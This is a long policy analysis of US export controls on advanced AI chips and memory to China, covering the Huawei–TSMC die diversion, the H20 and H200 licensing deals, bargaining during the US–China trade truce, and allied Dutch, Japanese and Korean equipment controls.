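CSIS's government sources said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, as Wccftech reports in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. A 910C joins two such dies, and about 75% of the packages survived assembly:

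2 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

PhoneArena's *Huawei's chip workaround could cost Apple's chipmaker over $1 billion* gives a higher estimate of nearly 3 million dies, enough for about 1.1 million chips. It also reports that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, and that Huawei said TSMC had made nothing for it since the 2020 rules.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion.

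At the lower estimate of 750,000, the chips would together have as much memory bandwidth as 500,000 H200s, more than five times what Nvidia sold to China under licence in autumn 2026. But Huawei could use the dies only because it also had foreign memory, so either leak alone would have been worth much less. Assembling a million packages takes 8 million HBM stacks, well over half of the stockpile Chinese buyers had built up by the end of 2024.

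Weak checks and slow rule-making caused both. Washington began approving chip sales as a concession only later, so the concessions cannot have caused them. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, after which Huawei's output would depend on SMIC and its machines.

### What the January 2025 rule changed

On 11 November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping China advanced chips made at 7 nanometres or better. The due-diligence rule that followed in January 2025 set up a general system under which foundries can no longer rely on an ordinary customer's description of an advanced chip.

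Under this rule, Sophgo's assurance would not have been enough. TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to package the chip, so someone other than the customer would have seen the finished product. This check matters because Huawei made the Sophgo dies far more powerful by joining them in pairs. A bare die sent to a Chinese address no longer qualifies.

In spring 2025, within months of the rule's introduction, the Institute for Progress judged that it should stop Huawei from using shell companies at TSMC (IFP). The institute based this forecast on the rule's design. The most likely remaining weakness is that a trusted designer could conceal its real customer, since the system relies on the designer to identify that customer.

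### The parity argument

Under the H200 licences, Alibaba may apply to buy an American chip with a TPP of 15,800, but if it designs a chip with the same performance, TSMC cannot expect permission to supply it. The case is plausible, since Epoch AI names Alibaba and Baidu among the Chinese companies that are expanding production of their own AI chips. One could argue that if Washington accepts that much computing power in Chinese hands, it should not matter who designed the chip.

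Until 2026, BIS would normally have refused both kinds of sale. The January 2026 rule treated them differently by opening case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States.

The new rule's conditions would exclude a Chinese design even if it took the same route as the H200. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A chip that Alibaba designs for its own data centres has no American sales, so its export limit would be zero.

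The requests that Patel and colleagues reported from the trade talks in September 2025 did not include more access to TSMC, though Beijing would be the obvious party to demand parity. The H200 decision three months later strengthened the case for parity, but the rule that put the decision into law did not provide for it.

Supporters of the H200 sales would have some trouble rejecting parity by their own reasoning. They want to keep China dependent on foreign technology, and an order that goes to TSMC gives SMIC less work and practice and leaves Washington able to cut off the supply later. But when Alibaba buys an H200, Nvidia gets the revenue and Alibaba's programmers keep using CUDA. When Alibaba orders its own chip, the money pays for a Chinese design team and Chinese software, and that team can later move its work to SMIC.

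Parity would also be harder to police than H200 sales. An H200 is a finished product whose performance anyone can measure, and its owner cannot combine two of them into one more powerful package. A foundry customer controls the design and can conceal what the dies are for, as the Sophgo case showed. A chip that matched the H200 would also need comparable memory, so TSMC would have to package it with Korean HBM3E for a Chinese designer. Accepting the argument for parity would therefore give Chinese chip designers access to both foundries and advanced memory, which selling Nvidia's finished chips does not do.

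### Competing for the same factories

Chinese companies already use TSMC's most valuable production lines in one lawful way, by buying from Nvidia. An order for H200s is also an order for TSMC wafers, HBM and TSMC packaging. In its March 2026 study, IFP asked when this leaves fewer chips for American customers, and set three conditions for newly made H200s:

1. Chinese and American orders compete for at least one manufacturing input.
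2. That input is in short supply.
3. The portion that goes to Chinese orders would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

The H200 competes with newer chips most directly for memory. It uses the same eight-layer stacks of HBM3E as Nvidia's newer B200, so Nvidia can put a stack into either chip. Wafers are less interchangeable, since the newest American chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and the H200 uses a 4-nanometre one. But the two processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. TSMC has been moving capacity from the older process to the newer one, and continued H200 production could delay that move.

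The evidence of shortage is strong. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory, and TSMC had sold out its advanced packaging into 2026. For the third condition, IFP cites Nvidia, which in March 2026 reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips to meet American demand while it waited for Beijing to allow imports.

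IFP then uses the number of memory stacks in each chip to estimate how much computing power American customers lose. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so 100,000 H200s use as many stacks as 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful, American customers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. This is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more HBM3E and that memory is what limits B200 production.

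For chips that Nvidia had already made, however, IFP found only weak evidence of harm. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, when few customers outside China wanted them. Its recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling that stock to China would harm American customers only if one of them would have bought the chips at the price Chinese buyers would pay, and the prices large buyers pay are not public.

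Nvidia's formal position follows from the terms of the licences. Applicants must certify that the exports will not cause "any delay fulfilling any existing or new orders" from customers in the United States, and that they will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The certification is easy to defend for the old stock but harder to defend for new production, because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 of demand for the company's newest chips that "we are going to be short".

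None of this loosens a control on Chinese orders at TSMC. The harm is instead to the American lead in computing power, and so far it has probably been small. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March 2026. On IFP's assumptions, they displaced at most 187,500 B200s, about 3% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the year. The new chips also turned out to be unnecessary, because the stock Nvidia held before it restarted production was nearly eight times the roughly 89,000 H200s it sold under license in the quarter to October.

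## Concessions as precedents in bargaining with Beijing

Beijing can use trade talks to ask for looser controls on memory, chipmaking equipment and foundry access, and Washington may find those requests harder to refuse once it has traded away the control on finished chips.

### How the H20 ban became tradable

Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls from transactional ones. Foundational controls, most clearly the limits on chipmaking equipment, are meant to contain China's chip and AI development. Washington holds transactional controls as leverage, to give up in exchange for something. By late May 2025, during a tariff war, the United States had blocked exports of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China. It soon agreed to scale the restrictions back, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). Withdrawing a restriction that is a few weeks old concedes little, because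 it only restores the earlier position.

The H20 ban is harder to classify. BIS imposed it on 9 April 2025 with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs a licence and takes effect without a public rule. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day, shortly after China put seven rare earths under export control. That timing suggests the ban was meant as leverage, but the security case for it was older. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *H20 Drama*, Heim recalled that many Biden officials had wanted to act against the H20 but ran out of time, and that the Trump administration justified the ban by arguing that the chip was too good. He also recalled officials saying, before trade talks in London in June 2025, that they would not negotiate over the H20.

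Beijing had by then stopped rare-earth exports and begun requiring licences for them. China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, and Gordon reports that the stoppage froze industries in the United States and Europe. In July, Washington lifted the H20 ban, and officials said for the first time that they had always intended the ban as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the reversal to rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such exchange. According to Heim, the Chinese side denied that the H20 had been part of the talks.

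The two governments were making other concessions at the same time. The day before the H20 announcement, China's competition regulator approved the takeover of Ansys, an American engineering-software firm, by Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. Rhodium Group suspects that Beijing approved the deal in return for American restraint on design software. Because several concessions overlapped and no terms were published, nobody outside the talks can say what, if anything, the United States received in return for allowing H20 sales.

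If the H20 ban was leverage from the start, trading it away reveals little about whether Washington would trade the HBM rule, which BIS wrote for security reasons before the trade war began. If officials banned the chip because they thought it was dangerous and then gave way under pressure, Beijing learned that pressure can get a security control lifted. The statements before the London talks fit the second account better. They also make it harder to rely on a declared red line now, since the one around the H20 lasted about a month.

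### Why one trade might lead to another

Biden-era officials had long maintained that technology controls were off limits in talks with China, so Beijing had little reason to use its leverage against them. According to the precedent argument, the H20 reversal changed Beijing's view of what Washington would trade. Beijing would then ask the United States to loosen the next control, and would be readier to withhold rare earths again because doing so had seemed to work. Rhodium Group predicted this in July 2025, writing that Beijing "may as well try to press for further concessions" now that the United States had bargained over a control.

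A simple condition makes the reasoning explicit. Pressing for a concession is worthwhile for Beijing if

p × V > C

where p is the probability that Washington gives way, V is what the concession is worth to Beijing, and C is the cost of the pressure, such as lost mineral sales and the risk of retaliation. Take invented values of 20 for V and 5 for C. If Beijing puts p at 10%, it can expect to gain 2 at a cost of 5, and it does better to leave the subject alone. If the H20 reversal raises its estimate to 40%, the expected gain is 8 and pressure becomes worthwhile.

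The argument holds only if a single trade raises p for controls that Washington has not yet traded. Beijing might instead conclude that Trump will sell finished chips but not the means of making them. Heim's remarks on ChinaTalk are consistent with either conclusion. He described the controls as layers that "stack with each other" and said "the AI chips are the first ones to fall", which could imply that the others will follow. But he added that the order made sense, because he would object far more strongly to selling China EUV lithography machines. On that view, chips go first because losing that layer does the least harm, and a government could stop there.

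### The request for memory

On 10 August 2025, less than four weeks after the H20 announcement, the Financial Times cited unnamed sources in reporting that Beijing wanted the US to ease export controls on HBM. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted this as part of a trade deal before a possible summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). The Financial Times said the controls were hampering companies such as Huawei in developing their own AI chips. One insider said that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

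The sequence matches what the precedent argument predicts and is the best evidence for it, but it isn't proof. The HBM rule was already eight months old, Chinese chipmakers badly needed the memory, and officials may have been asking for it before July. Beijing also risks little by asking. When C is close to zero, even a small chance of success justifies a request, so the request shows only that Beijing did not think refusal was certain. A threat to cut off rare earths unless Beijing got HBM would be much stronger evidence, but no such threat is publicly known.

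Heim thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was more valuable to Beijing than H20s because it would improve Huawei's own chips. He guessed that Beijing would like EUV machines even more but might consider them too much to ask for, because the first Trump administration had blocked them years before, whereas the HBM ban was recent.

That guess offers a second explanation, besides the memory shortage, for why the requests that Patel and colleagues reported left out lithography machines. Beijing may judge that Washington is less likely to relax a control the longer it has been in place, in which case the memory rule was most vulnerable to bargaining in its first year or two.

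### Putting a price on a licence

The revenue share attached to the chip sales is separate from the bargain with Beijing, in which rare earths would be China's concession. Nvidia pays the share to Washington, and China gives up nothing for it. Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the trade truce had produced the H20 licences and that the 15% share was added to raise money.

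In remarks that ChinaTalk replayed, Trump said he had asked Huang for a 20% share and settled for Huang's offer of 15%. He called the export restriction a "restrictive covenant", a term from property law, and said Nvidia should pay to be released from it. He also said he might make a deal on a version of Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Four months later he allowed the H200 instead and raised the share to 25%.

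Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that the payment signals to China and America's allies that American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee". His Republican counterpart, Moolenaar, warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said the deal suggested that the United States was deciding what to ban on "political whim", without carefully estimating the effect on Chinese military power.

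The fee is difficult to defend as a security measure, because handing over a quarter of the price doesn't change the risk an H200 poses in Shanghai. If that risk isn't serious, Nvidia should be free to sell the chip without paying. Heim said he could have accepted H20 sales in return for a real security concession from China, but that "money doesn't help you". Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested asking Beijing to stop harassing the Philippines, or at least spending the proceeds on drones for Taiwan or on enforcement at BIS.

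The fee also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. It was trivial for the H20, but for the H200 the sums are larger:

| Sales | Value | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, quarter to October 2025 | $50 million | $7.5 million (15%) |
| H200 family, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million (25%) |
| All 879,000 chips licensed by May 2026, at $27,000 each | $23.7 billion | $5.9 billion (25%) |

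The last two rows are upper estimates more than forecasts, because both assume that the 25% tariff applies to the full sale price and the last one prices every chip as an H200. An official who refused the whole batch would still have turned down billions of dollars.

In August 2025 Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" Washington later extended it to better processors but, as far as is known, not to memory or chipmaking machines. The model would suit memory poorly. Most HBM comes from two Korean companies, and the United States collects its share of H200 sales as a tariff when the chips pass through the country. Memory going from Korea to China has no obvious reason to make that detour. The toolmakers' position is closer to Nvidia's, and Heim assumed that they were all trying to call the president. Schneider doubted they would get far, because nobody in that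 industry had Huang's standing with Trump.

### The measures Washington held back

Beijing gained most clearly when Washington postponed new restrictions. The best-documented case is the Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of Entity List companies. BIS published it on 30 September 2025, eleven weeks after the H20 reversal, so the first concession on chips had not stopped the bureau from tightening controls. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in South Korea, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, after it had applied for about six weeks.

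BIS said at the time that a "second phase" would begin when the year was over, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. That phase did not begin on schedule. In September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension from 9 November to the same date. BIS gave no security reason for the delay. The rule was therefore still suspended in early December 2026, and BIS now treats a measure it introduced on security grounds as a term of a trade deal.

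The shelved listing of CXMT has a similar history. TrendForce's *U.S. Rumored to Mull Adding DRAM Giant CXMT* (2025) relayed reports from May 2025 that Commerce was considering listing CXMT, along with subsidiaries of SMIC and the flash-memory company YMTC. An interagency committee approved CXMT for the Entity List during 2025, along with the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but Commerce never published the decision, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). At least 75 of the companies made advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. By mid-June 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade.

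Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the reported delay "a positive signal". Not listing CXMT was a loss for the memory controls, since the company is China's best hope of making HBM.

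A wish to keep the truce is still a more likely cause of the delay than the H20. The delay also protected companies that had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland, makers of drones and robot dogs for the Chinese military, and dealers who had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. In December 2025 the administration also put off new tariffs on Chinese chips until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025). The truce explains all of these decisions, while a precedent set by the H20 explains the protection of the drone suppliers poorly. The timing also supports this, because Kessler's caution began with the truce, not in July. Japanese lobbying had already kept CXMT off the Entity List once, in December 2024, according to Grunewald and Akula.

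The Pentagon was less cautious. It put CXMT on its own list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, left it off a version released in February 2026 and restored it in June, according to the Korean report *中 CXMT, 美 국방부에 블랙리스트 취소 소송..."중국군과 무관"* (Kwon, 2026). CXMT has sued to be removed. But the list mainly limits contracts and research funding from the American military, and it does not stop anyone from selling CXMT equipment. Washington was willing to name the company publicly as long as doing so did not restrict trade.

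### What Washington got and what it kept

Defenders of the concessions can point out that under the truce China kept rare earths flowing to American manufacturers and suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into products from chips to military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that Beijing had imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for wider American chip controls. BIS had introduced the HBM rule that same month, and Beijing suspended the ban even though Washington kept that rule.

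It is unclear how much the chip sales contributed to this. The truce also covered tariffs, which matter to far more of the Chinese economy. Beijing also tried to make the H20 look worthless as a concession by warning companies off the chip almost as soon as Washington allowed its sale. Schneider suspected that this was partly tactical, since Beijing could give less in return for a chip it claimed not to want. Chris Miller suggested three possible motives: fear of espionage, a desire to help Huawei, and a desire to make Nvidia lobby Washington for more, perhaps including HBM.

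According to Gordon, Miller also expected resistance in Congress, the press and the bureaucracy to discourage further weakening. His forecast has held up for memory, but it proved wrong for finished chips within four months, when Trump allowed the much more powerful H200. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The known results of the May meeting include a pledge to buy Boeing aircraft. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the September results as a longer truce, talks on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, a working group on agriculture, coal sales and plans for communication on AI, with no change to chip controls.

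Washington does not appear to have granted any relief on HBM. On 7 December 2026, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) still described American rules as restricting foreign shipments of HBM to China. It also reported that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to two Chinese chip designers in October, and that its yields were 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Beijing therefore still had good reason to want Korean memory sixteen months after the Financial Times reported its request. As CXMT improves, a concession on HBM will be worth less to China, so Washington will be able to get less in return.

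Washington tightened its controls in November 2026, during the truce. A new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres abroad and narrowed the ways foundries can clear chips from unapproved designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. Bessent's Treasury, which was closely involved in bargaining with Beijing, had therefore helped write new controls while the bargain was still in force.

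China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. If Beijing sees the truce that way, it expects Washington to stop adding controls, whether or not it removes any. But Beijing's response was mild. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, which would otherwise have lapsed three days later. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the Straits Times that Beijing was being patient because different American agencies have "different practices". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

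By then Trump had lobbied Nvidia to reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports whatever others in Washington want. On Wilder's account, Beijing's hopes depend less on the H20 precedent than on Trump's known preferences, which the next president may not share.

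The next test comes on 10 January 2027, when the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of China's minerals ban expire, along with tariff relief and a pause on further Chinese rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

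## Allies and the demand for equal treatment

The United States cannot maintain the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory by itself, because Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make many of these products. If Nvidia sells processors to Tencent, Dutch or Japanese ministers may ask why their own countries' companies should keep turning away Chinese customers. If either government then loosens its rules or refuses to tighten them, the chip sales will have weakened the equipment controls even though American rules on equipment have not changed.

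### Moving first in October 2022

American companies lead the world in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including deposition and etching machines. The October 2022 rules singled out 11 types of advanced machine for which China had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace them by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

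Before the ban, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had little reason to develop rival machines, since they would have spent billions of dollars to win a small share of a market that American firms dominated. The ban changed that by removing American firms from China. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new machine costs $3 billion to develop. The developer would need 30 years to recover that cost if the machine earned $100 million a year in competition with American firms, but only three if it earned $1 billion a year in a Chinese market closed to them. It could then use its Chinese profits to challenge American firms elsewhere. The United States would have given up revenue and strengthened its competitors while hardly slowing China.

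Washington also wanted its allies to restrict lithography equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies together made more than 99% of the world's lithography steppers and scanners in 2019. The Dutch government had stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China that year, but China could still buy the older immersion machines.

The Biden administration consulted its allies but imposed its export controls before they had agreed to join. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, and each month of negotiation gave them time to buy more. CSIS adds that the administration also wanted to show it was willing to bear the costs it was asking allies to bear. In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from filling the gaps that American toolmakers had left.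 Some officials preferred to call this an "understanding", and the governments published no text, probably to give Beijing less reason to retaliate.

South Korea's role is different because the December 2024 control on HBM already binds Samsung and SK Hynix without a matching Korean rule. The United States needs the two companies to comply with American law and the Korean government to tolerate their compliance.

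### The credibility argument

In July 2025, in the week Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies argued at the Hudson Institute that this would lose the United States support abroad, Export Compliance Daily reported in *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*. American officials had spent years asking the Dutch and Japanese, on national security grounds, to match US controls. Kaushik worried that this request would be unconvincing if Washington might sell to China tomorrow "because it gets us a better trade deal".

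His argument is mainly about whether American controls will last. A government that restricts its own exporters loses sales immediately and risks Chinese retaliation, and it accepts this on the understanding that the United States will keep the same restrictions. If Washington then trades away its control, the ally has accepted the losses and the risk for nothing and is left to undo its own rule. An ally that expects this will want to wait, or will ask for something in return.

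A related complaint concerns fairness. Washington allowed licensed sales to China even though they made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales in 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On those figures, the United States would be asking a Dutch company for a far larger sacrifice than it was willing to impose on an American one.

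Doubts about whether American controls will last make allied governments more reluctant to restrict exports, but they could also discourage foreign companies from developing substitutes for American machines, an effect Kaushik did not mention. In the invented example above, the $3 billion machine pays for itself only if the Americans stay out of China for three years. A Japanese toolmaker that expects Washington to lift the ban after two would be unwise to build it. This effect would help little in lithography, because ASML's immersion machines already exist and the company only has to keep selling them.

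### What allied ministers and companies have said

Kaushik is an American predicting how foreigners will react. Dutch ministers have often commented on American export policy since he made that prediction, but their complaints have been about other things.

Most of their statements concern the MATCH Act, the bill that would force allies to adopt American equipment rules. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said after talks in Washington that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". He added that the matter touched the core of the Dutch economy and was for the Netherlands to decide (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*,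 2026). Sjoerdsma then told parliament on 26 November that if Congress passed the bill, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026).

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely imprudent" on 2 December and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Two days earlier, European trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

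These objections are about sovereignty and lost business. In the reported remarks, none of the three men argues that the United States lost the right to ask because it licensed the H20 or the H200. Those sales may still have had some influence, since diplomats may say in private what they leave out of a press statement, and a minister who wants a favour from Trump has good reason not to attack Trump's own decision. But the Dutch position can be explained without the chip sales, because any government would probably object to a foreign law that restricted where its largest company could sell.

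Neither the Japanese nor the Korean government is publicly known to have made a comparable complaint. Korean memory makers would find it awkward to make one, because they supply HBM to Nvidia and earn money when it sells an H200 in China. SK Hynix could reasonably ask why its memory may be sold to Tencent as part of an Nvidia chip but not to Huawei on its own, but it has not done so publicly.

Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, has cited Nvidia's sales to China to argue for equal treatment. In TechCrunch's May 2026 interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, the interviewer told him that Nvidia's Jensen Huang favoured selling widely while keeping the newest technology closer to home. Fouquet called Huang "totally right". He said Nvidia had found a balance by selling China older generations, and that "the same approach should apply to our products".

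The numbers in that interview appear to be reversed. As printed, Fouquet says that Nvidia keeps a gap of about eight generations and that ASML is "looking at two or three", which would be an argument for tightening the rules on ASML. He almost certainly meant that Nvidia may sell products two or three generations old while ASML has to go back eight. The H200 was only a generation or two old at the time, and Fouquet told Reuters the same month that the machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, eight generations ago (World Auto Forum's *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*).

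Read that way, his case has some force as a complaint about consistency, but counting generations is a poor way to compare processors with lithography machines. An old processor provides only its own computing power, while an old lithography machine can print wafers for many years. SMIC has even used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which the machines' designers never intended. Selling China machines that are two generations old might therefore help its chipmaking much more than selling it chips that are two generations old.

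Fouquet had also questioned US restrictions before the H20 reversal, so Nvidia's licences gave him a useful example for an argument he was already making. In September 2024, ten months before the reversal, he told investors that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case for them was getting harder to make (van Gerven, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*, 2024). That October, he said that most of ASML's Chinese business involved mainstream chips, which he called "very different from AI" (BNN Bloomberg, *ASML chief sees US pressure building for more China restrictions*, 2024).

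ASML could gain from the chip sales. When Washington announced the H20 reversal, The Edge Singapore noted that ASML stood to benefit if its customers sold more to China, since they would need more machines. The effect has probably been small so far, given how few licensed chips Nvidia delivered. Still, ASML has a reason to welcome looser rules on processors while it lobbies for looser rules on machines.

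### The gaps in allied rules

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted their exports since 2023. McGuire calls the new controls substantial, but they are narrower than the American ones in several ways.

| Control | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced machines, anywhere in China | Banned | Mostly banned, but some immersion lithography machines remain on sale |
| Other machines, for advanced Chinese plants | Banned | Only certain machines banned |
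| Maintenance at advanced Chinese plants | Banned | Largely allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Banned for most of them | Largely allowed |

Maintenance may be the most valuable of these to China. Lithography machines need constant adjustment, spare parts and software, and McGuire thinks Chinese plants probably could not keep their immersion machines running without ASML. American engineers had stopped visiting these plants three years before McGuire testified in November 2025, but allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities. Those staff could help raise output and yields as well as repair machines.

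The gap in controls on components takes effect more slowly. Toolmakers often design machines to accept the same part from several suppliers, and Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of such parts. A Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier of vacuum pumps or power generators can often turn to a Japanese one. Japanese parts therefore help China build machines that would eventually replace foreign equipment, which hurts Tokyo Electron as well as American policy.

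Allied companies have done well out of the difference. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers to whom American firms could not sell. Their total Chinese revenue rose by half over the same period. Together, the two figures imply that the restricted buyers' share of their Chinese sales at least doubled:

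3 ÷ 1.5 = 2

Some of this increase was the backfilling that the 2023 understanding was supposed to prevent, but some probably came from sales of lithography machines that no American company makes, which did not take business from American toolmakers.

Japanese lobbying helped keep the DRAM maker CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024. Tokyo Electron stood to lose substantial sales from a listing, because it sells the deposition and etching machines that CXMT needs to grow. BIS restricts what American engineers and companies may do for CXMT's advanced plants, but McGuire argues that the controls on equipment and technical support are much harder to enforce unless each site is specifically listed.

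The United States could close most of these gaps by itself. Its foreign direct product rule would apply to practically every modern machine, but the Biden administration exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, hoping to persuade them to tighten their own rules. McGuire proposes suspending the exemptions and restoring them for each country whose controls match the American ones, as the United States did when it built a coalition against Russia in 2022.

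The chip sales do not appear to have opened these gaps, since all of them existed by the end of 2024, when American policy on processors was still getting stricter. In June 2025, while the H20 ban was in force, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other countries must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling" and threatened to act alone if they did not comply (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). Washington reversed the ban a month later. By then, its allies had failed to match its rules for nearly three years while it bore the costs it had promised to accept.

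Money is enough to explain the reluctance. ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to NL Times. The Dutch government has also had reason to fear losing the company. The Diplomat's *The ‘Fab 4’ Allies Are Pushing Back on US Export Controls* links the government's caution to news that ASML, one of the country's biggest employers, was considering leaving its home town of Veldhoven.

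The remaining credibility argument is that the H20 and H200 decisions may have made existing gaps harder to close. Evidence for this would be a case in which the Dutch or Japanese government was ready to tighten a rule but held back because of Nvidia's licences. No such case is publicly known. The Dutch record is also a reason not to take loud objections at face value. The Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023, but introduced its own controls on ASML's machines the same year and tightened them several times afterwards, as Stan points out.

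In September 2024 the Dutch government took over from Washington the licensing of some immersion machines that American rules already covered. The Diplomat interpreted this as a move away from Washington. It also adopted the American restriction under Dutch law, which is how van Gerven describes it. The change let ministers decide individual applications and avoid having a foreign government regulate a Dutch company. For the Dutch government, equal treatment seems to mean having a say in the rules at least as much as having the right to sell whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell.

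### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

South Korea also has an interest in how Washington writes its equipment rules, because its two memory companies own large plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants need American machines, spare parts and maintenance. A strict reading of the October 2022 rules could have left them with ageing equipment that nobody was allowed to replace.

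Soon after the rules came out, BIS gave one-year authorisations to the Korean companies and to Taiwanese ones. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said at CSIS that the long-term arrangement would probably be a cap on how advanced the plants' technology could become. In October 2023 BIS instead made the permissions open-ended by treating the plants as "validated end users", a status that lets a named site receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

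BIS announced at the end of August 2025 that it would withdraw this status from 31 December. It said it intended to license the equipment the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. Reuters reported in late December that Washington had approved annual licences for 2026, so the plants could keep operating, but their owners would have to reapply every year.

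This gave South Korea a more direct grievance than anything in the Dutch case. Within about six weeks, the United States had reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia and made it harder for South Korea's largest companies to run factories there. BIS had drafted the withdrawal before the H20 decision, so that decision did not cause it. But a Korean official looking only at the results would still have seen an American chip company gain access to China while Korean companies lost some of theirs.

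Korean firms have gone along with the change partly because of their exposure in China. Each yearly licence gives Washington a chance to ask for something, such as strict compliance with the HBM rule. If SK Hynix shipped restricted memory to Huawei, it would risk both its plant in Wuxi and its business with Nvidia. This pressure has limits, however, because if BIS keeps the Korean plants from adopting newer technology, their Chinese customers may turn to CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC. That would strengthen the companies the memory controls are meant to hold back.

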